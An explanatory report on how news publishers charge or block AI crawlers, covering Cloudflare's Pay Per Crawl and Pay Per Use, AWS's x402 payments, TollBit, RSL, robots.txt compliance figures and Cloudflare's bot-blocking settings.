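# Charging AI companies each time they access news content

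## How AI companies take news from the web and what charging per access means

Pay per crawl is a charge that an AI company pays a publisher each time the company's crawler, a program that loads web pages automatically, fetches one of the publisher's pages. News publishers became interested in this charge because chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, can give readers the substance of an article without a visit to the publisher's site. Publishers earn their money from visits, through advertising and subscriptions. The charge would give them some income from the AI company instead.

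### One article, fetched three ways

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an investigation into the local water company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells website owners about three programs that may fetch it.

GPTBot is a training crawler, which collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models. Training slightly adjusts a model's numerical parameters in response to each text, so the article has a small but lasting effect, mixed with the effects of everything else in the collection. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post for the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, describe training data as "permanently absorbed" into the AI. The newspaper gets no link and no reader in return. OpenAI can keep its copy and train several models on it, so one fetch may be enough for years, though a company that wants corrections and new articles has to send its crawler back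 to the site.

OAI-SearchBot is a search crawler that helps build an index, a database that ChatGPT's search feature consults to answer questions. Sites that block it can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as bare navigational links. The newspaper may get something back for allowing this crawler, since an answer that cites its article can link to it. Search crawlers also revisit pages repeatedly, because an index goes stale. Conroy reports in *Making AI search smarter*, another Cloudflare post of July 2026, that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots of all kinds goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. If the newspaper charged for every fetch, a good part of its fees might therefore come from visits that bring the AI company nothing new, and the company would have a reason to stop making them. OpenAI already pays Cloudflare for hints about when pages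 change, as Southern (2026) reported in November in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*.

On Thursday someone in the town asks ChatGPT whether the water company has paid its fine. ChatGPT-User, a user-triggered fetcher, may load the article immediately. The system puts the text into the model's prompt with the question, and the model uses it to write an answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) calls this method retrieval-augmented generation, also known as grounding. OpenAI gets material for one answer. Articles are fetched this way only when users ask about them, so an article about a current scandal may be fetched thousands of times, unless the company answers from a stored copy.

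Other companies divide the work in a similar way. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User for Anthropic, and one search crawler and one user-triggered fetcher for Perplexity, an AI search company. However, if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl once and use the result for both purposes. Some companies also use a mixed-use crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI training. Lee and Becker put Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers in this class.

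Publishers have traditionally used robots.txt, a public file that states which crawlers may fetch which pages, to treat these programs differently. The newspaper could use it to allow OAI-SearchBot but not GPTBot, and so appear in ChatGPT's search while keeping its articles out of training. OpenAI treats the two settings as independent. But compliance is voluntary, and the server will still send pages to a program that ignores the file. OpenAI warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts its fetches.

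### The exchange of crawling for visitors

For almost thirty years, search engines copied newspapers' pages, and publishers mostly welcomed it. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), by its chief executive Matthew Prince, says that Google copied the content for search and sent back traffic, which publishers could turn into advertising income or subscriptions. Neither paid the other for the copying. Sadeddine and colleagues also say that publishers tolerated indexing because it brought them visitors.

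The bargain worked because a results page showed only a headline and a line or two of text, so anyone who wanted to know what the water company had done had to click. An AI answer can replace the article. The person who asked on Thursday about the fine wanted one fact, and once ChatGPT has supplied it, that person has little reason to click. Somebody who wants the whole investigation still has to go to the newspaper. The loss therefore depends on the kind of question, and its overall size has to be measured and is somewhat disputed. It also began before chatbots, since Google had been placing short answers on its own results page for years, as Prince points out.

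Sadeddine and colleagues extrapolate from a scenario in which language models have completely replaced search engines. If readers stopped visiting publishers' sites, publishers would lose the income and the incentive to produce news, and the AI systems that rely on their work would eventually run short of it too. This suggests that AI companies as a group have an interest in keeping newspapers in business. A single AI company has much less reason to pay, because it can draw on the reporting whether it or a competitor funds it.

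### Free access, a flat licence, or a price per fetch

A publisher that wants AI systems to have its pages at all can let them in on one of three sets of terms.

With free access, publishers continue the old practice of leaving their content open and hoping for links. This is sensible for some sites. Lee and Becker observe that a small site's main problem is often that people can't find it, in which case a fee would make things worse.

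Under a flat licence, an AI company pays a publisher a fixed sum for broad access to its content. The best-known example is OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The publisher knows what it will earn, and the AI company can fetch as much as the contract allows without paying per access. But when Cloudflare launched its own charging system in July 2025, it called one-off deals "an insurmountable challenge if you don't have scale and leverage". Sadeddine and colleagues agree that such deals suit only large publishers, since a blog or a small newspaper can hardly negotiate with every AI company in turn.

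Flat licences have nonetheless multiplied. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's July 2026 review by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. By September the analyst Rob Kelly had logged 99, and training rights were becoming a less common part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). It is less clear whether this growth will continue. In October, Pachal (2026) wrote in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the big agreements seemed to be slowing down. On 30 November, Davies (2026) reported another in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, a multi-year deal between the magazine publisher and Meta.

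Payment per access removes the need to negotiate. The publisher posts a price, and a crawler's operator either accepts it or goes without the page. Without payment, the server returns HTTP 402 ("Payment Required") instead of the article. A newspaper with no lawyers to spare can do this as easily as News Corp can. However, the sums are much smaller than those in a negotiated contract. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises an industry guide that gives a tenth of a cent as the lowest price Cloudflare's system accepts. At that price, a million fetches earn $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share, and a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to match News Corp's $50 million. Publishers may charge much more than the minimum, but the comparison gives an idea of how much crawling, or how high a price, it would take for payment per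 access to replace a contract.

Under a flat licence, the AI company risks paying for content it hardly uses, whereas a price per fetch puts the risk on the publisher, whose income then depends on how much the AI company chooses to crawl. According to the guide that Rijo describes, one clear advantage of charging per fetch is that each charge corresponds to a request in the publisher's own server logs, so the publisher doesn't have to trust the AI company's figures. The main weakness, according to the guide, is that the AI company pays only once for a page its crawler stores, however many answers it later draws from the copy, so in the newspaper's case Monday's fetch might cover every question asked on Thursday.

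### From TollBit to pay per use

The first of the recent proposals to attract much notice came from TollBit, a startup founded by Olivia Joslin and Toshit Panigrahi, which announced in March 2024 that it had raised $7 million. A publisher's security tools divert crawlers to TollBit, which offers them a licence at the publisher's price and keeps a cut, according to *Startup Aims To Help Publishers Collect Fees from AI Companies* (Schiffrin and Mateen, 2024). Joslin expected AI systems to fetch current information each time a user asked for it, which would make use easy to count. Schiffrin and Mateen had doubts about the demand, because the plan assumed that AI companies would pay for more than a couple of news sources, and they might instead buy the day's news from whichever paper was cheapest. By mid-2026 TollBit's marketplace listed more than 8,000 publishers, according to *AI is eating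 your journalism*, a guide for newsrooms, but that figure doesn't show how many of them AI companies pay.

Cloudflare entered with far more reach, as more than 20% of the web sits behind it. It is a content delivery network, whose servers stand between a website and its visitors and can block or charge them. According to The Decoder, it had offered customers a one-click block on AI crawlers since July 2024. On 1 July 2025 it began blocking training crawlers by default on sites new to Cloudflare, unless the owner chose to admit them. The same day, it opened a private test of Pay Per Crawl, which lets site owners admit a crawler for free, charge it or block it. Charging depends on blocking because AI companies have no reason to pay for pages they can crawl for free.

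A year later, Pay Per Crawl was still in restricted testing, and Cloudflare proposed charging for use instead. Announcing the change on 1 July 2026, Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value", since an AI system may cite a page in thousands of answers after a single crawl, while a page that is crawled repeatedly may never appear in an answer. Under pay per use, the charge depends on whether content appears in, or contributes to, an AI search result or answer. Cloudflare first experimented with two small search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com, then opened the scheme to wider testing on 30 September (*Pay Per Use*, 2026). AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts. Publishers therefore lose the main advantage of pay per crawl, which was that they could check charges against their own logs. Those logs record when a page is fetched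 but not how it is used afterwards.

Other companies moved toward similar schemes that autumn. In September, Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google had been quietly expanding its own licensing scheme. In November, Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content in AI search. Deck (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that the collective weighs how an AI product used the content and whether it credited the publisher. Charging per request has continued alongside these schemes. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* that Cloudflare began a closed test of per-request charges for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for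 a user, at about the time it opened Pay Per Use.

### What the crawlers come for

How much a charge per fetch would collect, and for what, depends on the mix of fetches. The fullest figures come from Cloudflare, which sorts requests from the AI crawlers it has verified by the purpose that each operator declares. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives these shares for July to September 2026, with the remainder for news sites worked out by subtraction:

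| Purpose of the request | All sites | News and media sites |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| Mixed use | 38.9% | 47.7% |
| Search | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| User-triggered | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Undeclared | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Cloudflare's data should be read with care, partly because the company sells publishers tools to block and bill crawlers, so it gains when they conclude that AI companies take a great deal and give little back. It also has AI companies as customers. A more practical problem is that Cloudflare keeps revising its labels, which changes past figures. Weiss and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that training had grown from 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. When TechnologyChecker retrieved the data again in October, the spring 2025 figure had become 33%. Search's share for August 2026 fell from 16% to 8% between one retrieval and the next, though the traffic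 itself had not changed. The revised data still shows a rise in training, but a much smaller one than first reported.

Other companies also find that training is the largest category, and they too have something to sell. In a 2026 report cited by Fortune (2026), the security firm HUMAN puts training crawlers at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, though it found that their share was shrinking. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, found that training crawlers were the largest category throughout 2025, while search crawlers and fetchers grew in the second half. TollBit's data, reported by Digiday, differ more from Cloudflare's on the trend. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, TollBit recorded a fall of about 15% in training crawls, while live retrieval rose by about 33% and search indexing by about 59%. Cloudflare's training share rose over the same months. Both may be right, because TollBit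 counts visits to its own publisher customers, while Cloudflare reports shares of a total across every kind of site.

In the table's news column, which is the relevant one for the regional newspaper, search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers make up about 9% of requests. Their visits lead most directly to an answer and perhaps to a reader. The true share of such visits must be higher, because mixed-use crawlers also fetch for search. Mixed-use crawlers make nearly half of all requests, but the newspaper cannot tell from its own logs which of those fetches will bring it readers through search and which will be used to train a model.

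## How a crawler is identified, quoted a price and billed

To bill for a page, a publisher has to know which company is requesting it, and the ordinary web provides no reliable way to find out. Most of Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl system is designed to identify the company, and the payment itself is fairly simple. A year later, Amazon launched a system that partly avoids the problem by taking payment before it releases the page.

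### What the publisher chooses

Suppose the regional newspaper's site uses Cloudflare, and Cloudflare has admitted the paper to its test. The paper sets each AI crawler on a list to Allow, Charge or Block, the three options in Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025). Allow gives the crawler pages for free, which makes sense if its operator already has a flat licence. Charge gives it a page only if its operator has agreed to pay. Block refuses it access, whatever its operator offers.

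The Allow option also matters for crawlers that serve the public. Creative Commons' *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025), a brief from the nonprofit behind the free copyright licences, warns that indiscriminate charging could shut out researchers, educators and cultural institutions. A newspaper can easily exempt a well-known archive's crawler, but a doctoral student's home-made program is harder to exempt because it is unlikely to be on any list of known crawlers.

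The paper then sets a default price for the whole site. Cloudflare doesn't allow different prices for different crawlers, according to its *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*, so the paper can't charge a training crawler, which may need an article only once, more than a fetcher that returns every day. It can, however, vary the price by page. Its server attaches a price to a page when sending it to Cloudflare, which uses that price instead of the default. The water company investigation could then cost more than the weather forecast. (The sample script in Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* documentation rounds prices to the nearest cent, so a paper that copied it unchanged would turn a price of $0.004 into zero.) Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* that Cloudflare's and Amazon's systems let publishers set prices but don't directly help them work out what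 to charge.

Some pages should be free even on a site that charges. A crawler that can read the home page will find links to articles its operator might want to buy. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced in December 2025 that publishers could exempt such pages from charges. Cloudflare never charges for robots.txt or the sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages.

Small publishers face two practical obstacles to using these settings. The first is that Cloudflare applies its general security rules before Pay Per Crawl, so a crawler blocked by those rules is never quoted a price. A newspaper that has switched on the one-click block on AI bots must switch it off before it can charge any of them, then use the individual settings to keep out the crawlers it doesn't want. The second is that Cloudflare limits who can join the test and lists charging only under enterprise plans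 with Bot Management, a more thorough bot-detection service. If Cloudflare keeps the plan requirement after the test, it will exclude many of the small publishers that have the most to gain from a posted price.

### How the crawler proves whose it is

Each request on the web carries a user agent string, a line of text that names the program sending it. Any program can call itself "GPTBot", the name of OpenAI's crawler. When pages were free, a false name did little more than let a program fetch pages the publisher might have refused it. Once the name determines who pays, a company could use a false one to fetch pages at a competitor's expense. A server can also check the internet address a request comes from, but Creative Commons notes that operators have got round both checks. Many of the new charging systems therefore use cryptography.

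Cloudflare identifies crawlers using a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. The crawler's operator generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret, publishes the public key on the web and registers the public key's location with Cloudflare. Whenever the crawler requests a page, it uses the private key to compute a signature, a string of characters that depends on the key and on chosen parts of the request. Cloudflare looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature, as anyone with that key could. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes.

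In Cloudflare's example, the signature covers the name of the site, so a signature made for one newspaper doesn't work at another. It expires after an hour and includes a value meant to be used once, which makes it possible to spot a copy of an earlier request. In December 2025, Cloudflare added a requirement that the signature cover the crawler's price offer. Otherwise, someone who intercepted a signed request could raise the offer from one cent to four dollars and send it on, and the operator would appear to have agreed to that price.

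Besides signing its requests, an AI company must apply to have its crawler added to Cloudflare's list of verified bots and follow Cloudflare's policy for them. A verified crawler can then download a list of the sites that charge it, so the AI company can plan its spending instead of discovering paid sites by trial and error.

The signature shows who sent a request, but not what the company will do with the page. It also can't expose a bot that hides its identity, because such a bot won't sign its requests.

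### Two ways to buy a page priced at $0.004

Suppose the newspaper has priced the water company investigation at $0.004, and a registered crawler wants it.

The crawler can find out the price before making an offer. It sends a signed request with no offer, and Cloudflare withholds the article and returns HTTP 402 with the price. If its operator is prepared to pay that much, the crawler repeats the request with an offer of $0.004. Cloudflare then returns the article with HTTP 200, the normal code for success, and confirms the charge. The offer has to match the price exactly. If the paper raised its price to $0.005 between the two requests, the crawler would receive another 402 and could decide again.

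A crawler can instead state a maximum price in its first request. If the publisher charges $0.004, a crawler that offers up to $0.01 gets the article immediately and pays $0.004, because Cloudflare charges the publisher's price even when the crawler's maximum is higher. A crawler that offers up to $0.002 pays nothing and receives a 402 response with the $0.004 price. Its operator can then raise the offer.

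Stating a maximum price saves one request for every page bought, which adds up for a crawler that wants a million pages. It also works well on sites where prices vary, since the operator doesn't need to know each price in advance. Asking for the price first is more cautious, and probably suits a company that wants to judge whether an unusually expensive page is worth it. Neither method allows haggling. Because the price is fixed, understating the maximum never makes a page cheaper and may mean the crawler doesn't get it.

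The table sets out what happens to various requests for the article, using the error codes in Cloudflare's documentation.

| Crawler's request | Cloudflare's response | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, no offer | 402, with the price | None |
| Signed, exact price of $0.004 | 200, with the article | $0.004 |
| Signed, maximum of $0.01 | 200, with the article | $0.004 |
| Signed, maximum of $0.002 | 402, with the price | None |
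| Signed, exact price of $0.01 | 402, with the price | None |
| Offer of $0.004 without a valid signature | 400 ("Bad Request") | None |
| Signed offer of $0.004, but payment fails | 403 ("Forbidden") | None |

In the fifth row, the crawler's offer of $0.01 fails even though it is higher than the paper's price. An exact price is meant to show that the operator has seen and accepted a particular figure, so it has to match the paper's price.

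### From single charges to a monthly payment

Cloudflare records a charge each time it delivers a page in response to a valid offer. It later adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the publisher. Cloudflare acts as merchant of record, meaning it is formally the seller, so the publisher never has to invoice an AI company, and the AI company deals with one supplier instead of thousands. Stripe, an online payments company, processes the payments, and both the publisher and the crawler's operator need to connect a Stripe account.

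If the crawler bought 20,000 of the newspaper's pages in a month at $0.004 each, its operator would owe $80. Cloudflare doesn't bill for errors, but it does bill for repeat visits, even to a page that hasn't changed. A crawler that fetched the investigation every day for 30 days would pay 12 cents for it. Cloudflare leaves spending limits to the operator. The maximum price caps the cost of each page but not the total, so a badly programmed crawler could keep buying the same article. Cloudflare advises operators to save the charge confirmation that comes with each page, which gives them their own record of the bill.

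It is harder for a publisher to check what it is owed. According to Cloudflare's *Manage payouts*, payments go out monthly, subject to a settlement period and a minimum amount, so a small site might wait some time for its first one. The publisher's dashboard doesn't show the balance. The publisher can see how often Cloudflare has charged each crawler and, if it sets a single price, can calculate its earnings from that, but it has to ask Cloudflare's staff for the official figure. Such gaps are normal in a product that is still being tested.

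### When the crawler has no account

If the newspaper chooses Charge for a crawler whose operator has never set up billing with Cloudflare, the crawler gets no pages and the newspaper isn't paid. Cloudflare says this is equivalent to a block, with the added benefit of telling the operator that it could pay in future.

A paper that sets every AI crawler to Charge therefore blocks every AI company that hasn't signed up, and loses any links it might have received in those companies' answers. It would be sensible to charge only the crawlers the paper can do without. Search engines are a particular concern, as Cloudflare warns that charging their crawlers may harm a site's position in search results.

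An HTTP 402 response doesn't always include a way to pay. Customers on any of Cloudflare's paid plans can send one instead of the usual 403 when they block a crawler, with their own message, such as an address for licensing enquiries. The crawler's operator then has to get in touch and negotiate, much as before.

### Amazon's system takes payment before delivery

Other designs also usually let the publisher set the price. They differ more in how they recognise bots and how they treat bots that don't pay.

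| System | Who identifies the bot | Who sets the price | Who handles the money | What happens without payment | What the AI company needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Cloudflare, by signature | Publisher | Cloudflare, through Stripe | Cloudflare withholds the page | Registration, signed requests and a billing account |
| AWS | AWS, by signature, address or behaviour | Publisher | Coinbase, which settles payments to the publisher's wallet | AWS withholds the page | A funded wallet and compatible software |
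| TollBit | The publisher's security tools | Publisher | TollBit | The bot gets a request for payment instead of the page | Willingness to follow the redirect and pay |
| Really Simple Licensing | Nobody, unless the site adds a gatekeeper | Publisher | Varies with the licence | Nothing, unless the site adds a gatekeeper | Willingness to read the terms and obey them |

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its system on 15 June 2026 for sites that use CloudFront, its content delivery network. Like Cloudflare's, the system responds to a request for a paid page with HTTP 402. The crawler then pays using x402, an open protocol that lets one program pay another.

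Suppose the newspaper uses CloudFront, and an AI agent requests the investigation for someone in the town. The 402 response gives the price, the accepted payment networks and the newspaper's digital wallet address. The price is in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to hold the value of a dollar). The agent signs an authorisation to pay from its own wallet and sends the request again. According to AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works*, AWS checks that the authorisation is valid and the funds are sufficient, then fetches the article from the newspaper's server. A service run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase then settles the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, before the agent receives the article. If the newspaper's server fails to supply the article, AWS skips the payment. If the payment fails, AWS withholds the article and returns another 402.

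Each authorisation works only once, so nobody can copy one and use it to buy another page. But an agent that loses its connection after paying might have to pay again. The protocol's optional payment identifier lets the agent retry for up to 15 minutes without a second charge.

AWS takes payment before it delivers a page, so a bot's identity matters less than it does to Cloudflare, which delivers on credit and has to know whose account to bill. AWS classifies a bot as verified if the bot signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, or if it comes from a documented address range and matches known details of its operator. It classifies a bot as unverified if it recognises the bot only from its user agent string, behaviour and the reputation of its address. The publisher may charge either group, allow it in for free or block it. An unverified bot with a funded wallet can therefore buy a page on AWS,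 but it would get an error from Cloudflare until it signed its requests.

AWS also gives the publisher more control over prices, which it can set by section of the site, by category of bot and by whether the bot is verified. The newspaper could charge a training crawler more than a search crawler, or charge unverified bots extra. A test mode lets it try the whole process with play money before it charges anyone.

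The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, highlights that the buyer needs no new accounts, invoices or access keys. This is convenient for an agent that needs one article from a newspaper it has never dealt with. The system may be less suited to bulk crawling, because AWS waits for the payment to settle before it releases each page. That delay should hardly affect an agent buying a single article but could considerably slow a company collecting millions.

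AWS takes no share of the publisher's revenue and charges nothing for the feature beyond its standard firewall prices. However, the publisher has to accept stablecoins and either manage a wallet or find a provider to do it, which may put off a regional newspaper. In June, AWS described payment through Stripe as "coming soon". AWS recognises more than 650 types of AI bot and agent, including OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. It can therefore quote GPTBot a price, but OpenAI can choose not to pay and go without the page.

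### Agents that pay as they go

Cloudflare is building something similar. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni of Cloudflare, describes agents that arrive at a site with a wallet and a budget that a person has set once. Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets site owners set up such payments in a few clicks. One example is a local newspaper that licenses articles at the moment of reading, without a licensing deal or a login. Each payment would leave a receipt, so the newspaper could prove which agent had fetched which page. Cloudflare would then have one system that bills known crawlers through their accounts and another that lets agents pay on the spot.

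You.com, one of the small search companies in Cloudflare's pay-per-use experiments, has a buyer-side version of this idea. According to Conroy, its agents can pay for a single piece of premium content on demand, without an advance commitment. This could suit an agent that needs one paragraph of the newspaper's investigation to answer one question, and whose operator would never license the whole site.

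The arrangement is much less well defined than Pay Per Crawl. Conroy doesn't say who identifies the agent, sets the price or collects the money. He says that the AI companies in these experiments bring their own payment models and that Cloudflare supplies the infrastructure, which suggests that You.com designed the terms and that Cloudflare may identify the agents and handle the payments. Nothing in his description requires an agent to pay for a page it could get for free, so the scheme presumably depends on the publisher keeping its premium content behind a paywall or a block. It also depends on You.com giving its agents money to spend.

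### TollBit's redirect

A publisher's own security tools stop bots and redirect them to TollBit's platform, which handles the sale. Davies wrote in *Media Briefing* in July 2025 that publishers can charge different crawlers different rates there, which Pay Per Crawl doesn't allow. Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's co-founder, told Davies that there was "tons more complexity here" than a single charge for every bot would suggest.

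Because of this separation, a publisher can sell access without moving its site to a particular content delivery network. But the redirect depends on the publisher's tools recognizing the crawler. If the newspaper's security software mistakes a crawler for a human reader, the crawler gets the article without being sent to TollBit. A crawler that is sent to TollBit but has no arrangement to pay there doesn't get the article, just as it wouldn't under Cloudflare's system.

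By July 2025 TollBit was also letting publishers charge for each query a bot put to their content, as an alternative to charging by the page, using a Microsoft protocol called NLWeb. The newspaper could then charge for answering a question about the water company's fine instead of for the whole article.

### Terms without a gate

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard way for a website to publish the terms on which AI companies may use its content. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and Quora were among its early backers. Datamation's *Publishers Launch Payment System to Make AI Companies Pay for Content* (2025) lists three payment options: a subscription, a fee for each crawl, and a fee each time an AI system uses the content in an answer. The newspaper could, for example, ask for a fee whenever an answer drew on its investigation. RSL therefore covers more than Cloudflare's 402 response, which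 quotes a price only for delivering the page.

RSL's weakness, as Datamation emphasises, is that it depends entirely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. Robots.txt has the same weakness. An AI company has to send a crawler that looks for the terms and then choose to honour them. A fee for each answer would also rely on the company's own count of its answers.

A publisher can combine RSL with a system that does withhold pages. In September 2025, Fastly, another content delivery network, was developing a system that would admit only crawlers whose operators had paid. Cloudflare's customers can already include a link to their RSL terms when they refuse a crawler, so that its operator can see what a licence would require. The RSL file supplies the terms, and the content delivery network enforces them against the crawlers it recognises. On a site without such a system, a crawler that ignores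 the terms still gets the article, and the publisher has to rely on whatever legal rights it has.

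## Whether crawlers that do not pay can be kept out

A charge earns a publisher money only if an AI company that refuses to pay can't access the page. The regional newspaper can ask crawlers to stay away, which costs nothing but works only on companies that choose to comply. It can also have its content delivery network block any crawler that identifies itself. To block crawlers that pose as human readers, it has to rely on detection, which is less dependable and sometimes blocks real readers.

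Most of the evidence on how well these defences work comes from Cloudflare and TollBit, which both sell them. TollBit regularly counts bots that ignore publishers' wishes, and the web page for its latest count, *State of the Bots* (2026), also advertises the company's "bot & agent paywall".

### What robots.txt can do

The newspaper would probably start by using its robots.txt file to ask OpenAI's crawlers to keep out. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot, one of those crawlers, by July 2025. A rule can also admit a crawler, so the share that refused GPTBot may be lower.

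TollBit compares publishers' rules with the requests bots make. TollBit (2025) published the first two results in the table, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported the next two, and PPC Land (2026) reported the last. "Page fetcher" is TollBit's name for a user-triggered fetcher.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Share that went against robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Requests from all AI bots | 3.3% |
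| Second quarter of 2025 | Requests from all AI bots | 13.26% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Scrapes by all AI bots | 30% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Scrapes by ChatGPT-User alone | 42% |
| First half of 2026 | Identified page fetchers on European sites | About 15% |

TollBit counts any request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has said about robots.txt. A fetch by ChatGPT-User therefore counts even though OpenAI warns that the file may not apply to that agent. This is a fair measure of how often bots fetch pages that publishers have asked them not to, but it can't show how often AI companies break their own commitments. Some bypasses may also be innocent, because OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed robots.txt file, and a crawler still using the old version would presumably add to the count.

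The 30% and 15% figures are not directly comparable, so the last row is not evidence that AI companies became more obedient in 2026. The 30% is a share of scrapes by all AI bots, while the 15% covers only page fetchers on European sites. Publishers there have written fewer rules for some of the newer fetchers. Just 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

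The rise from 3.3% to 30% is easier to interpret, since those rows count roughly the same thing, but part of it may come from publishers adding rules. A bot that behaved exactly as before would bypass more rules if more sites disallowed it. PPC Land makes a similar point about comparisons between bots. ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on more sites than any other fetcher, but more sites also disallow it, and a fetcher can't break rules on sites that haven't named it.

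ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each loaded disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named that bot in robots.txt. This may overstate the problem, because a single fetch in six months is presumably enough for a site to be counted. Still, if a newspaper relied on robots.txt alone, the companies running those three bots could get its articles without paying.

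### Fetches that a person asked for

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT-User as complying with robots.txt, reasoning that a fetch a user initiates is not automated crawling, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, Perplexity-User. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which it says generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic, by contrast, stated in February 2026 that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including its user-triggered fetcher, Claude-User.

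The case for OpenAI's position compares ChatGPT-User to a web browser, which loads a page because a person wants to read it and which nobody expects to check robots.txt first. If someone in the town pastes the address of the water company investigation into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, ChatGPT-User is doing much the same job, fetching a page for one reader on request. Robots.txt was a way to manage programs that crawl sites on their own schedule. Applying it here would also let publishers decide which software their readers may use, which seems hard on, say, a blind reader who has an assistant read articles aloud.

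That argument is weaker when the person never chose the page. The person who asked on Thursday whether the water company had paid its fine didn't mention the newspaper. ChatGPT's software picked the article, and the person may never have seen the paper's site or its advertisements. To the newspaper, this looks more like a search engine than a browser. The newspaper's wishes are also clear, because its rule names ChatGPT-User. The user would lose fairly little if ChatGPT obeyed the rule, because it could offer a link or draw on another source.

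The browser analogy seems right when the user supplies the address, but rather strained when the assistant chooses the source. The same fetcher can make both kinds of request, and the newspaper's server probably can't distinguish them.

A newspaper that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User in robots.txt gives up its place in ChatGPT's search answers, because OpenAI honours the rule against OAI-SearchBot, but ChatGPT-User may still load its articles. IAB Australia, an advertising industry body, concluded in July 2026 that robots.txt is not a reliable control for live agents, PPC Land reports.

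OpenAI's position is about whether its fetcher has to follow a publisher's request. The newspaper's server may still refuse to send content, and a publisher that wants to charge for those fetches needs to block them.

### Blocking crawlers that give their names

When ChatGPT-User identifies itself, a content delivery network can return an error instead of the article, whether or not OpenAI thinks robots.txt applies. Posing as another bot helps a crawler only if the newspaper admits that bot, and signatures such as Web Bot Auth make this kind of impersonation harder.

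Since July 2026 Cloudflare has let all its customers, including those on the free plan, set separate rules for three kinds of automated behaviour, which Lee and Becker call Search, Agent and Training in Cloudflare's announcement. Search and Training cover the crawlers used for those purposes. Agent covers user-triggered fetchers like ChatGPT-User and AI systems that operate a browser, such as Claude driving Chrome. A bot that does more than one of these things belongs to each matching category.

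At the launch, a site owner could allow each category, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with ads. Cloudflare automatically detects which pages carry ads. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, a block applies to the verified bots in a category and to some unverified ones that behave the same way.

The ads option treats an advertisement as a sign that the owner meant a person to see the page. Training crawlers and agents may take that person's attention away, whereas search is most likely to send visitors back. The option suits a newspaper funded mainly by advertising. It makes less sense for one funded mainly by subscriptions, because its most valuable articles may carry no ads and the rule would leave them open to crawlers. A subscription paper would do better to block on every page.

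Cloudflare has scaled back the blocks it planned to set by default for new sites. Under the July plan, every site that joined from 15 September would have started with training crawlers and agents blocked on pages with ads. On 21 August, *Say it once* (Lee, 2026) announced a narrower arrangement. New customers who tick a box saying that their site makes money from pages with ads get a no-training setting called Disallow. All other new customers start with no blocks, not even the block on training crawlers that Cloudflare made the default in July 2025. Lee mentions no default for agents, so a newspaper that joined today would apparently have to set its own block on ChatGPT-User.

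*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disallow, in the version Cloudflare released on 15 September, writes the site's refusal into robots.txt and blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Some mixed-use crawlers, including Googlebot, can still access the pages because the site's place in search depends on those crawlers.

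Cloudflare now also generates a site's robots.txt from the owner's blocking settings, unless the owner turns off this feature, called Bot Preference Sync. Lee explains that some crawler operators use a mismatch between the file and the settings as an excuse to ignore the file or try to get round the block. The feature adds new bots to the file as Cloudflare identifies them, so a small newspaper doesn't have to keep its own list. But it follows only the settings for whole categories of bots. If the paper had licensed its articles to Anthropic and wanted to refuse everyone else, it would have to turn the feature off and write the exception by hand.

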